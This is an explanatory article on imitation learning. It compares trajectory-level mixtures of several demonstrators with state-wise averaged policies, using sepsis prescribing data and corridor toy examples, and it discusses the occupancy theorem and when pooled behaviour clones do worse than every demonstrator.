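# State-wise averaged policies and trajectory-level mixtures of human demonstrators

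## What are the ways to pool several demonstrators into one policy?

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of people, called demonstrators, doing the task. Real logs rarely come from a single demonstrator or from several who are equally expert, though textbook treatments often assume they do. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of electric vehicle data, where drivers of very different skill contribute to one dataset and nobody has graded them. Demonstrators can also differ without any of them being worse. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two expert drivers, one who puts speed first and another who puts safety first.

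A program that learns from such logs has to combine several people's habits into one policy. It can pick one person and act like that person from start to finish, or it can mix everyone's actions at each step. These two methods can produce quite different behaviour from the same logs.

### One kind of patient, many doctors

In septic shock, the body reacts so violently to an infection that the patient needs drugs called vasopressors to maintain blood pressure. Doctors may add a steroid. Trials suggest that steroids shorten the shock and modestly lower short-term mortality, but they can also weaken muscles, raise blood sugar and lead to new infections, and the guidelines leave much to the doctor. *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* (Soni, Minturn et al., 2025) covers 5,322 patients in 26 intensive care units. Among the 115 doctors who had treated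 at least ten of them, the share of patients who got a steroid within two days ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%.

Not all of that spread comes from the doctors. Some had few patients, and patients and units differ too. Once Soni and colleagues controlled for patient and doctor characteristics, their model attributed 10.1% of the variation to the individual doctor and 16.5% to the unit. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management*, found something similar for 88 emergency doctors. The median time before a sepsis patient received antimicrobials ranged from about 90 to 218 minutes depending on the doctor, but the doctor explained only about 5% of the variation. So it is a simplification to say that each doctor has a fixed policy of their own, although individual doctors do account for some of the variation.

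The theory describes treatment as a sequence of decisions. At each step the patient is in a state $s$ and the doctor chooses an action $a$, here whether to start the steroid. The state should include whatever matters for the choice. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, suggest the patient's current measurements, the last treatment and its outcome, and a few simple summaries of earlier history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A run, or trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is one patient's stay from the first state to the last.

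Each step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards. A policy's score is its expected return, the average over many runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The choice of reward matters. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that death is an important but sparse signal, and that rewarding short stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early.

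Harms can have an account of their own. Each step then also carries a cost $c(s,a)$, say one unit for every day of dangerously high blood sugar, and a budget $\kappa$ limits the total. In the standard formulation, which Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, a policy is acceptable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \kappa.$$

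This limits only the average over runs, so a single run can go far over the limit. Zhao warns that such a limit may therefore not be enough in medicine, where one rare violation can be severe.

The last piece of notation is the occupancy $d_\pi(s,a)$, the expected number of times in a run that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Summing over actions gives $d_\pi(s)$, the expected number of visits to the state. If the return discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the occupancy discounts later visits in the same way. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that the occupancy settles the expected return:

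$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

### Why people pool logs

One reason to pool demonstrators is to get more data. A single doctor sees only a fraction of the situations that arise in a hospital, and a model can learn little about a state that appears only twice in its data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues write that, under the standard guarantees, fitting a separate policy to each demonstrator requires each person's log to grow in proportion to the number of states. They describe fitting one model to everyone's data as common practice in robotics and in the pretraining of language models.

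Often there is no choice, because the logs do not say who did what. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats this as a frequent situation when several experts supply the data. Hospital records can be like that too. Soni and colleagues had to work out the responsible doctor from the digital signatures on clinical notes, one day at a time. Peltan and colleagues had an algorithm that matched 98.4% of the records to a doctor, and went through the rest by hand. (A day-by-day match also allows for a patient who changes doctors halfway through, so that the run has no single author. The formulas below ignore this and assume one demonstrator per run.)

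The third reason is the need for a baseline policy, meaning existing behaviour that people accept and that a new policy must at least match. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that in medicine or dialogue systems the logs usually contain what people observed and did, but not the policy they followed. Someone therefore has to estimate the baseline from the logs, and if several people produced them, the estimate is a pooled policy.

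### Three pooled policies

Suppose $k$ demonstrators have policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and demonstrator $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the runs, with the shares adding up to one. We write $d_i$ for the occupancy of $\pi_i$.

The trajectory-level mixture picks one demonstrator at the start, person $i$ with probability $w_i$, and follows that person for the whole run. The probability of any complete run is then the weighted average of its probabilities under the individual demonstrators:

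$$P(\tau \mid \text{mixture}) = \sum_i w_i\, P(\tau \mid \pi_i).$$

In the hospital, this is an admissions desk that assigns each new patient to one doctor for the whole case. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use the construction for programs that explore an unfamiliar environment. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) uses it for imitation, with learned policies in place of people. The program draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Pooled logs have the same form. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, model them as the result of drawing a person, recording a whole run and discarding the name. They specify in a footnote that the mixing happens between trajectories, not between individual actions.

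A trajectory-level mixture follows the demonstrator it drew for the whole run, so the early part of a run may reveal who was drawn and thus help predict the rest. Hazan and colleagues note that for this reason a rule of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ may not be able to reproduce the mixture. The mixture is in general a history-dependent policy, meaning that its choice of action can depend on all the states and actions so far in the run.

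The fixed-weight average has no such memory. At every state it draws a demonstrator afresh, with the same weights everywhere, and takes that person's action:

$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Under a state-wise averaged policy, the patient gets a new doctor at every decision, drawn at random with the same probabilities each time. An engineer can build this policy by fitting a separate policy to each doctor and averaging their action probabilities. *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) averages an ensemble of learned policies with equal weights. DAgger, a training method in which an expert labels the states that the learner visits, uses a two-member version. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as blending the learner's decisions with the expert's at each step, with most of the actions coming from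 the expert in the early rounds.

A similar method is to take a vote at each step. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015), every policy votes for its preferred action, the action with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. *SEERL* (2020) also recommends a majority vote when actions are discrete. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) considers a majority among human drivers, one skilled on highways, one in the city and one off-road. Voting drops minority choices. If two of three doctors would wait and the third would start the steroid, the voting policy always waits, whereas the fixed-weight average with equal weights starts the steroid a third of the time. With two demonstrators who always disagree, though, every vote is a tie, and breaking ties by coin toss gives exactly the fixed-weight average with weights of one half.

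The visit-weighted average also draws afresh at every state, but the weights change from state to state. Each demonstrator's weight is proportional to how often that person's runs pass through the state:

$$\pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\, d_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)}\, \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

People build the visit-weighted average without meaning to when they use behaviour cloning on pooled data. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action from the state. The pooled clone is a model trained this way on all the demonstrators' data, and it equals the visit-weighted average when states are exact and data is unlimited.

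The reason is simple counting. Cloning looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, and in each state that policy just copies the observed frequencies. If the logs contain state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, and action $a$ followed on $N(s,a)$ of those occasions, the estimate is $N(s,a)/N(s)$. This is the formula of Simão and colleagues, who fill in equal probabilities for states that never occur in the data. Now suppose there are $n$ runs. Person $i$ supplied $w_i n$ of them, passed through $s$ about $w_i n\, d_i(s)$ times, and took action $a$ on a fraction $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of those visits. Add this up over all the people, divide $N(s,a)$ by $N(s)$, and $n$ cancels. What remains is the formula for $\pi_{\text{visit}}$. (Plain counts match undiscounted visits. For a discounted return, Laroche and colleagues multiply each record from step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ before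 counting.)

The weight in that formula is also the probability that a record of state $s$ came from person $i$, and both *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) and *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) write it that way. The 2020 paper calls the result a fictitious policy because it does not exist until someone performs the cloning.

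*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that cloning normally gives every recorded state-action pair the same weight. A demonstrator who supplies more pairs therefore has more influence on the policy. The 115 doctors in the steroid study had caseloads of 10 to 192 patients, so the busiest would have the most influence on a clone of their records. Even with equal caseloads, a doctor whose patients stay in shock for longer would supply more records of shock and so have more influence on what the clone does during shock. Matsson and colleagues keep only the most common action in each state of a model fitted to many practitioners' records, which again counts records rather than practitioners.

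The equal-weight average of two policies is easy to confuse with an average weighted by how often each demonstrator visits a state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use the equal-weight average to explain why a clone of pooled logs can perform badly. However, they define the clone as the policy that maximises the likelihood of the pooled records, which gives the visit-weighted average. The two averages agree in states that both demonstrators visit equally often, and can differ where one visits more often.

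When actions are numbers, such as doses or steering angles, a model that minimises squared error, as in *Get Back Here* (2023), learns the mean action rather than the action probabilities discussed above.

### A corridor with two exits

One toy example is a corridor with three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and an exit at each end. Each run starts in a cell chosen uniformly at random and ends when the walker leaves through either exit. Every step earns a reward of −1, so a quicker exit gives a higher return.

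There are two demonstrators. The left-walker always steps left and exits after one step from cell 1, two from cell 2 and three from cell 3, an average of 2 steps. The right-walker always steps right and, by symmetry, also averages 2 steps. Both therefore have an expected return of −2. Neither always takes the shortest route. For example, the left-walker crosses the whole corridor from cell 3, even though that cell is next to an exit.

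Suppose the left-walker and the right-walker each supply half of the runs. The left-walker visits cell 1 on every run, cell 2 on the two thirds of runs that start in cell 2 or 3, and cell 3 only when starting there. The right-walker's visits are the mirror image. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the two averages.

| Cell | Left-walker's visits per run | Right-walker's visits per run | Chance of a step left, fixed-weight average | Chance of a step left, visit-weighted average |
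|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The fixed-weight average goes left or right with equal probability in every cell. The visit-weighted average favours the nearer exit in the two end cells, because most of the records from cell 1 come from the left-walker on its way out, and most of those from cell 3 come from the right-walker. The trajectory-level mixture has no column in the table because its next step depends on more than the current cell. A single coin toss before the run selects which walker to follow, so if the first step goes left, every later step also goes left.

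All three policies use the same two people in equal shares, and each person gets out in 2 steps on average. Which of the three policies can score worse than both people?

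## What does mixing state by state change, and what does it leave unchanged?

The trajectory-level mixture and the two state-wise averages all draw on the same people's actions. Writing out the probability of a complete run helps show where they differ.

A run of $T$ steps starts in state $s_0$ with probability $p_0(s_0)$. After each action, the environment moves to the next state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These factors do not depend on who is acting, so we can multiply them all together into one number, $E(\tau)$. Under the trajectory-level mixture, the run then has probability

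$$P(\tau \mid \text{mixture}) = E(\tau) \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Each of the $k$ terms in the sum stands for one person doing the whole run. Under the fixed-weight average, the sum and the product change places:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{fixed}}) = E(\tau) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of assigning a demonstrator to each step:

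$$P(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{fixed}}) = E(\tau) \sum_{(i_0, \dots, i_{T-1})} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} w_{i_t}\, \pi_{i_t}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

There are $k^T$ such assignments, of which only $k$ keep the same person throughout and the rest switch people at least once. The visit-weighted average expands in the same way, except that the weight at each step depends on the state.

Suppose two doctors face the same ten yes-or-no decisions for every patient, regardless of earlier answers. One always says yes and the other always says no. If each treats half of the patients, the mixture produces only two kinds of run, all yes and all no. The fixed-weight average produces all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences equally often, so only 2 runs in 1,024 follow one doctor from start to finish. The visit-weighted average gives the same result here, because both doctors face every decision equally often. Under either average,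 the acting doctor typically changes four or five times per run.

If the two doctors disagree on $m$ decisions and one of them has weight $w$, the share of the averaged policy's runs that a single doctor could have produced is $w^m + (1-w)^m$. Decisions on which they agree don't affect this share. With equal weights and three disagreements, it is a quarter. With unequal weights, most of these runs follow the doctor with the larger weight. Suppose one doctor treats 90% of the patients and the two disagree on all ten decisions. The averaged policy then follows the busier doctor throughout in about 35% of runs and the other doctor in only one in ten billion, while the trajectory-level mixture follows the other doctor in one run out of ten.

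There are also policies that switch only a few times per run. Ghugare and colleagues define a family of them: follow one demonstrator for a random number of steps, draw another, and repeat this $n$ times. They prove that, as $n$ grows, the set of states such a policy can reach from a given starting point never shrinks, and it may grow. They place the pooled clone at the far end of this family, with a switch possible at every step. (In one sentence they describe the clone as drawing a demonstrator from the same distribution each time. That would be the fixed-weight average. The formula they give for the clone has weights that depend on the state.)

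### Same visits, different runs

Switching between demonstrators mid-run can change where a run ends without changing how often each state is visited overall. Ghugare and colleagues show this with a five-state example. One demonstrator starts in state 1 and moves right, through state 3, to state 4. The other starts in state 2 and moves up, through state 3, to state 5. States 4 and 5 are dead ends, and each demonstrator supplies half of the runs. Both pass through state 3 once per run, so the visit-weighted average policy moves right or up there with equal probability.

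| Route | Share of runs, trajectory-level mixture | Share of runs, visit-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 → 3 → 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Under both policies, every run passes through state 3, and half of the runs pass through each of the other four states. The policies differ only in which states follow which. From state 2, the visit-weighted average has an even chance of ending in state 4, although neither demonstrator ever goes from state 2 to state 4. Ghugare and colleagues use this counterexample to prove Lemma 4.1, that the pairs of earlier and later states under a pooled clone can differ from the pairs in the logs. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the pooled policy visits states as often as the mixture does, but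 that what comes after a given state and action is in general different.

Collecting more runs cannot remove this difference, because none of them would go from 2 to 4. This matters for policies that take a goal as an input and learn from pairs of states within the same run. Ghugare and colleagues tested one such method in mazes, on routes between places that had never appeared together in one run. Training on ten times as much data brought little improvement.

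Run lengths can change as well. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one that leads back to the same state and one that ends the run. Their demonstrator repeats the looping action a fixed number of times and then stops. Similarly, a doctor might give every patient nine daily doses of a drug and stop on the tenth day. If the record shows the same state every day, it contains nine decisions to continue for every decision to stop, so a clone trained on it stops with probability 1/10 each day.

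The clone's patients also get nine doses on average, but one in ten gets none and about 12% get twenty or more. The doctor's courses are all the same length, while the clone's vary in length according to a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses before the first head.

Laroche and colleagues prove, however, that every run the original behaviour could produce still has a positive probability under the clone. In this example, the clone gives exactly nine doses in about 4% of cases.

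### New sequences and new states

In the ten-decision and five-state examples, only the sequences in the new runs are new. Each state is one that some demonstrator visits, and each action is one that some demonstrator takes in that state.

The visit-weighted average policy never leaves the set of states that at least one demonstrator visits. In any state, a demonstrator who never goes there has weight zero, so the policy can only take an action that some visitor took. That visitor could also have reached the state the action leads to, so the same argument applies at the next step.

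The fixed-weight average has no such protection, because each person keeps the same weight even in states that person has never visited. For example, the left-walker and the right-walker from the corridor might come to a fork in a path, where each branch requires one more choice between left and right. The left branch has a pit on the right, and the right branch has a pit on the left.

Both walkers are safe. The left-walker takes the left branch and keeps left, and the right-walker takes the right branch and keeps right. But either would step into the pit on the other's branch. With equal weights, the fixed-weight average picks a branch at random and then acts like the other branch's walker half of the time, so it falls into a pit in half of its runs. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the probability of a fall is $2w(1-w)$, which is still 18% when one walker supplies nine tenths of the runs. Longer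 branches raise this probability. If each branch requires five such choices, each with a pit on the wrong side, the equal-weight average falls in 31 runs out of 32.

The visit-weighted average never falls. All the records from the left branch come from the left-walker, who therefore has weight one there, and likewise for the right-walker on the right branch. In this example the visit-weighted average equals the trajectory-level mixture, because once the walkers separate, the state is enough to tell whose run it is.

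The fork also shows a practical problem with the fixed-weight average, which needs each person's action probabilities even in states that person never reaches. The logs contain no evidence about those probabilities. For example, a doctor who never starts a steroid never decides when to stop one. A model fitted to that doctor's records will still output a probability of stopping for a patient on steroids, but only by extrapolating. An equal-weight average of this model and another doctor's uses that extrapolated probability in every decision about whether to stop a steroid.

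(A real pooled clone comes from limited data and can make errors of its own, which may carry it to states outside the logs.)

### Why the expected return stays the same

In the five-state example and the dosing example, the visit-weighted average changed the runs but kept the expected visits. This holds in general. Write the occupancy of the trajectory-level mixture as

$$\bar d(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i(s,a), \qquad \bar d(s) = \sum_a \bar d(s,a).$$

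This is simply the average of the demonstrators' occupancies, since the mixture follows person $i$ in a share $w_i$ of its runs. The occupancy theorem states that the visit-weighted average has exactly the same occupancy:

$$d_{\pi_{\text{visit}}}(s,a) = \bar d(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The proof treats visits as a flow, like water in a network of pipes. It begins by rewriting the policy. Since $d_i(s,a) = d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$, the definition of the visit-weighted average turns into a ratio,

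$$\pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar d(s,a)}{\bar d(s)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar d(s,a) = \bar d(s)\,\pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s).$$

Next comes the conservation of flow. Every visit to a state $s'$ is either the start of a run or an arrival from some earlier state. For each demonstrator, therefore, the expected visits to $s'$ equal the expected starts there plus the expected arrivals. The equation only adds and multiplies by constants, so it also holds for the weighted average of the demonstrators:

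$$\bar d(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \bar d(s,a)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if the return is a plain sum. Now replace $\bar d(s,a)$ by $\bar d(s)\,\pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s)$:

$$\bar d(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s} \bar d(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The equation no longer has terms for the individual demonstrators. It is the flow equation for someone who follows $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ from the start, so the visits under $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ satisfy it too.

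No other set of visits satisfies the same equation. Substituting the right-hand side into itself $n$ times gives the expected visits that $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ makes to $s'$ in its first $n$ steps, plus a remainder for later steps. When $\gamma < 1$, the remainder shrinks to zero because each substitution multiplies it by another factor of $\gamma$.

Without discounting, the remainder vanishes if every run of $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ eventually ends. If there are finitely many states, every run does end, because $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ always has some chance of finishing. From any state it reaches, some demonstrator went on to finish, and $\pi_{\text{visit}}$ can take every action that demonstrator took. The substitutions then leave only the occupancy of $\pi_{\text{visit}}$, which equals $\bar d$. Laroche and colleagues use the same flow equation in their proof, which also covers infinite sets of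 states.

Since the expected return is the sum of occupancy times reward, it follows that

$$J(\pi_{\text{visit}}) = \sum_i w_i\, J(\pi_i).$$

The expected return of the visit-weighted average is the weighted average of the demonstrators' expected returns. It therefore cannot be lower than that of the worst demonstrator or higher than that of the best. The same result holds for expected total cost.

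When the theorem applies, neither the trajectory-level mixture nor the visit-weighted average can score worse than every demonstrator, but the fixed-weight average can. For example, if falling into a pit loses 10 points and nothing else affects the score, both walkers at the fork score 0 and their equal-weight average scores −5. The proof fails at its first step for the fixed-weight average, because averaging with fixed weights does not generally give the action probabilities $\bar d(s,a)/\bar d(s)$. It does if, for each state where the demonstrators disagree, they all visit that state equally often.

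### The corridor, step by step

We can check this by hand in the three-cell corridor. The visit-weighted average policy steps right with probability 1/4 in cell 1, 1/2 in cell 2 and 3/4 in cell 3.

Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the expected number of steps to an exit from each cell. From cell 1, the walker takes one step and then, with probability 1/4, has to continue from cell 2. From cell 2, one step leads to cell 1 or cell 3. Hence

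$$h_1 = 1 + \tfrac14 h_2, \qquad h_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_3, \qquad h_3 = 1 + \tfrac14 h_2.$$

By symmetry $h_1 = h_3$, so $h_2 = 1 + h_1$, and the solution is $h_1 = h_3 = 5/3$ and $h_2 = 8/3$.

| Starting cell | Left-walker | Right-walker | Trajectory-level mixture | Visit-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |
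| Average over starts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Runs again average 2 steps, so the expected return is −2, the same as for the two people. The expected visits per cell are also the same. Under the mixture, each cell gets 2/3 of a visit per run. Under the visit-weighted average, cell 2 gets 1/3 from runs that start there, plus a quarter of the 2/3 visits to each end cell, for a total of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Cell 1 gets 1/3 from runs that start there, plus half of the 2/3 visits to cell 2, for a total of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

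The visit-weighted average makes both short and long runs more common but leaves the mean length unchanged. A run by either walker takes one, two or three steps, with equal probability. The average policy exits in one step half of the time, in two steps a quarter of the time and in three steps an eighth of the time. In the remaining eighth of its runs, it moves back and forth for more than three steps, which neither walker ever does.

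### Who proved the theorem?

Recent papers disagree about where the theorem comes from. Ghugare and colleagues credit Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis and a handbook on Markov decision processes. In 2022, Laroche and colleagues knew of no formal proof and had found the theorem stated only in unpublished lecture notes, Szepesvári's *The Fundamental Theorem*. The notes give the ratio formula for the policy and leave most of the algebra to the reader.

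Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, who wrote the 2022 paper with a third researcher, corrected its account of the result's history in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023). They write that books have for decades reported the result for countable states and actions, and they present the extension to continuous states as their own contribution.

A closely related construction goes back at least to Derman and Strauch's *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (1966). It turns any history-dependent policy into a simpler one that depends only on the current state and time. In state $s$ at time $t$, the simpler policy takes each action with the probability that the original takes it, given that the original is in $s$ at time $t$.

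Their proof is by induction on time. Both policies start in the same state. If their joint probabilities of states and actions match at one time step, their state probabilities match at the next, because the environment is the same. Their action probabilities then match too, by the definition of the simpler policy. The survey chapter *Total Reward Criteria* credits this paper and another by Strauch with showing that such a policy can replace any other for a given initial state.

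The version with a clock preserves more than the version without one because it matches the probability of each state and action at every time step, not just the total over the run. A clone can have this property if its input includes the step number. In the dosing example, a clone given the day gives nine doses and stops on the tenth day, as the doctor does. But the version with a clock still does not preserve whole runs in general. In the ten-decision example, the step number adds no information, so the clone still switches between the doctors.

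To reproduce the mixture's distribution over whole trajectories, a policy must generally remember more than the current state. Strauch and Veinott (1966) proved in *A property of sequential control processes* that a single policy with memory of the past can always reproduce a mixture that chooses one policy at random at the start of each run.

### When does the theorem apply?

The theorem assumes that new runs start in the same states, with the same probabilities, as the runs in the logs. Szepesvári stresses that the matching policy depends on this starting distribution. In the corridor, for example, if every new run began in cell 2, the visit-weighted average policy built from the old logs would take 8/3 steps on average, while each person would take 2.

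No other memoryless policy could match the mixture's average of 2 steps from all three cells, either. The first step from cell 2 always leads to cell 1 or cell 3, so a memoryless policy that averages 2 steps from each of those cells averages 3 from cell 2. The mixture avoids this because its next step depends on which way it was already going.

The theorem also requires the expected number of visits to be finite. This is guaranteed by discounting with $\gamma < 1$, or by runs that end after a finite number of steps on average. Laroche and colleagues note that logs of complete runs satisfy the condition. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes show that the theorem can fail when the expected number of visits is infinite. Feinberg and Sonin (1996) had already constructed examples in *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* in which no policy that ignores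 the time step has the same occupancy as a given policy that uses it. The condition is a technicality for treatments that end and tasks with a time limit.

The discounting of the weights is easier to get wrong, because ordinary cloning counts every record equally. In the dosing example, equal counting gives a 10% probability of stopping each day. If the return is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day, the clone that matches the doctor's discounted occupancy stops with a probability of only about 5.9% a day, because the doctor always stops on the last day, which has the least weight.

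So a clone trained in the usual way preserves the expected total reward but not necessarily the expected discounted reward. Adding the step number to the state fixes this, because all records from the same step then have the same factor, which cancels from the ratio.

Real logs are most likely to violate the condition on the states. The flow equation uses $p(s' \mid s,a)$, so the recorded state and the action must be enough to determine the probability of each next state. They must also determine the expected reward. Demonstrators can use more than the current state, because Laroche and colleagues prove the theorem for any history-dependent policy. Their version does not require the same person to act throughout a run, so it also covers a patient who passes from one doctor to another halfway through, a case that the formulas for the three pooled policies left out. Demonstrators may even act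 on unrecorded factors, such as habit or mood, provided that these have no other influence on the patient.

The guarantee about the expected return no longer holds when the missing information also affects the outcome, because the arrivals in the flow equation then no longer depend only on the recorded state and action. Suppose a doctor notices at the bedside that a patient is sicker than the chart shows, and chooses the treatment accordingly. Patients with the same recorded state then have different prospects, which are related to the treatment they received. A clone with access only to the chart gives some of the sicker patients the treatment that the doctor had kept for the healthier ones.

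## When does the pooled policy earn less than every demonstrator?

When the occupancy theorem's conditions hold, the expected return of the visit-weighted average lies between those of the worst and best demonstrators. If a pooled policy earns less than every demonstrator, at least one of those conditions must have failed. New runs might start in different states from the logged ones, as in the corridor when every run begins in cell 2. The other possible causes are the wrong weights, information missing from the log, a time limit that stops long runs, and too little data.

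### Fixed weights

In the three-cell corridor, the fixed-weight average of the left-walker and the right-walker tosses a fair coin at every step. Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ again be the expected number of steps to an exit from each cell:

$$h_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_2, \qquad h_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_3, \qquad h_3 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_2.$$

The solution is $h_1 = h_3 = 3$ and $h_2 = 4$, so runs average 10/3 ≈ 3.33 steps. The expected return is −3.33, compared with −2 for each demonstrator, even though every step is one that a demonstrator would have taken in that cell. The visit-weighted average avoids this loss only because it favours the nearer exit in the end cells.

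The loss grows with the length of the corridor. Suppose every run starts in the middle and each exit is $m$ steps away. Both demonstrators then take exactly $m$ steps. For the coin-tossing walker, the expected time from a cell $x$ steps from the middle is

$$T(x) = m^2 - x^2.$$

The expected time $T(x) = m^2 - x^2$ is zero at the exits. The average of $T(x-1)$ and $T(x+1)$ is $m^2 - x^2 - 1$, so adding one step gives $T(x)$ again. Starting from the middle, each person reaches an exit in $m$ steps, while their fixed-weight average takes an expected $m^2$ steps. If the exits are 10 steps away, these times are 10 and 100 steps.

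Unequal weights reduce the delay because the walker then drifts towards one exit. If the right-walker has a weight of 0.9, the averaged policy moves right by a mean of 0.8 cells per step and takes about 12.5 steps to get out. With a weight of 0.7 it takes 25 steps, and with 0.6 about 48. The averaged policy is slower than both demonstrators at any weight strictly between zero and one.

The visit-weighted average takes exactly 10 steps in the same corridor. Only one walker visits each side, as at the fork, so the policy keeps going the way it started.

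In a corridor, we can calculate what fixed weights will do. In general this is much harder, because the pooled policy's score is not a simple function of the demonstrators' scores. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of fixed weights keeps the expected cost at or below a given level. Nobody knows an efficient method that always works, and probably none exists.

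Their proof uses a task with two decisions. The first policy drawn determines which room the run enters. The run is then penalized if the second draw gives the same policy or one of its neighbours in a given network. A single policy followed throughout is always penalized, so averaging helps in this task. If we replace the penalty with a reward, each policy earns the reward on every run when followed alone, but an equal-weight average of two policies that are not neighbours earns it on only half of its runs.

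### Information missing from the log

A pooled clone can end up as the same coin-tossing walker, even though it does not use fixed weights. Suppose the log of the three-cell corridor records only "in the corridor", not the cell. Each walker contributes an average of 2 records per run, all left moves for one walker and all right moves for the other. Half of the records are therefore left moves, and the clone goes left half of the time in every cell. It averages 3.33 steps, and in the long corridor it takes 100 steps instead of 10.

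If several states look the same to the learner, each demonstrator's weight is still proportional to that person's total visits to all of them. In the corridor these totals are equal, so the weights are one half everywhere.

The walkers' own policies do not depend on the cell, so a learner that sees only "in the corridor" has all the information it needs to match them. It could average 2 steps by always going left. It does worse only because it mixes the policies of two people who undo each other's steps.

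A single demonstrator can cause the same problem by acting on something the learner cannot see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a corridor called 1D-Lighthouse, whose cells run from $-N$ to $N$. Each run starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only the cells up to $i$ steps away. For the student, one teacher with two possible goals is like two demonstrators, one who walks left and one who walks right.

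Weihs and colleagues prove a general result about such students, which they call policy averaging. If $o$ is what the student observes in state $s$, the best imitation is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big],$$

the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that look like $o$, weighted by how often each occurs in training. In the Lighthouse corridor, the student tosses a coin until it comes within $i$ cells of an end. From then on it knows where the goal is and goes straight there. (This assumes that training covers all states evenly. If the student learned only from the teacher's own runs and remembered its last step, it could learn to keep going in the same direction.)

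Suppose $N = 10$ and $i = 1$. The teacher takes 10 steps. The best student with this view picks a direction, walks 9 steps until it sees the end, and then needs either 1 or 19 more, for an average total of 19. The imitator averages $9^2 = 81$ steps before it sees an end and 10 more after that, for a total of 91. This is 81 more than the teacher takes. The student's narrower view accounts for 9 of those extra steps, and averaging accounts for the other 72.

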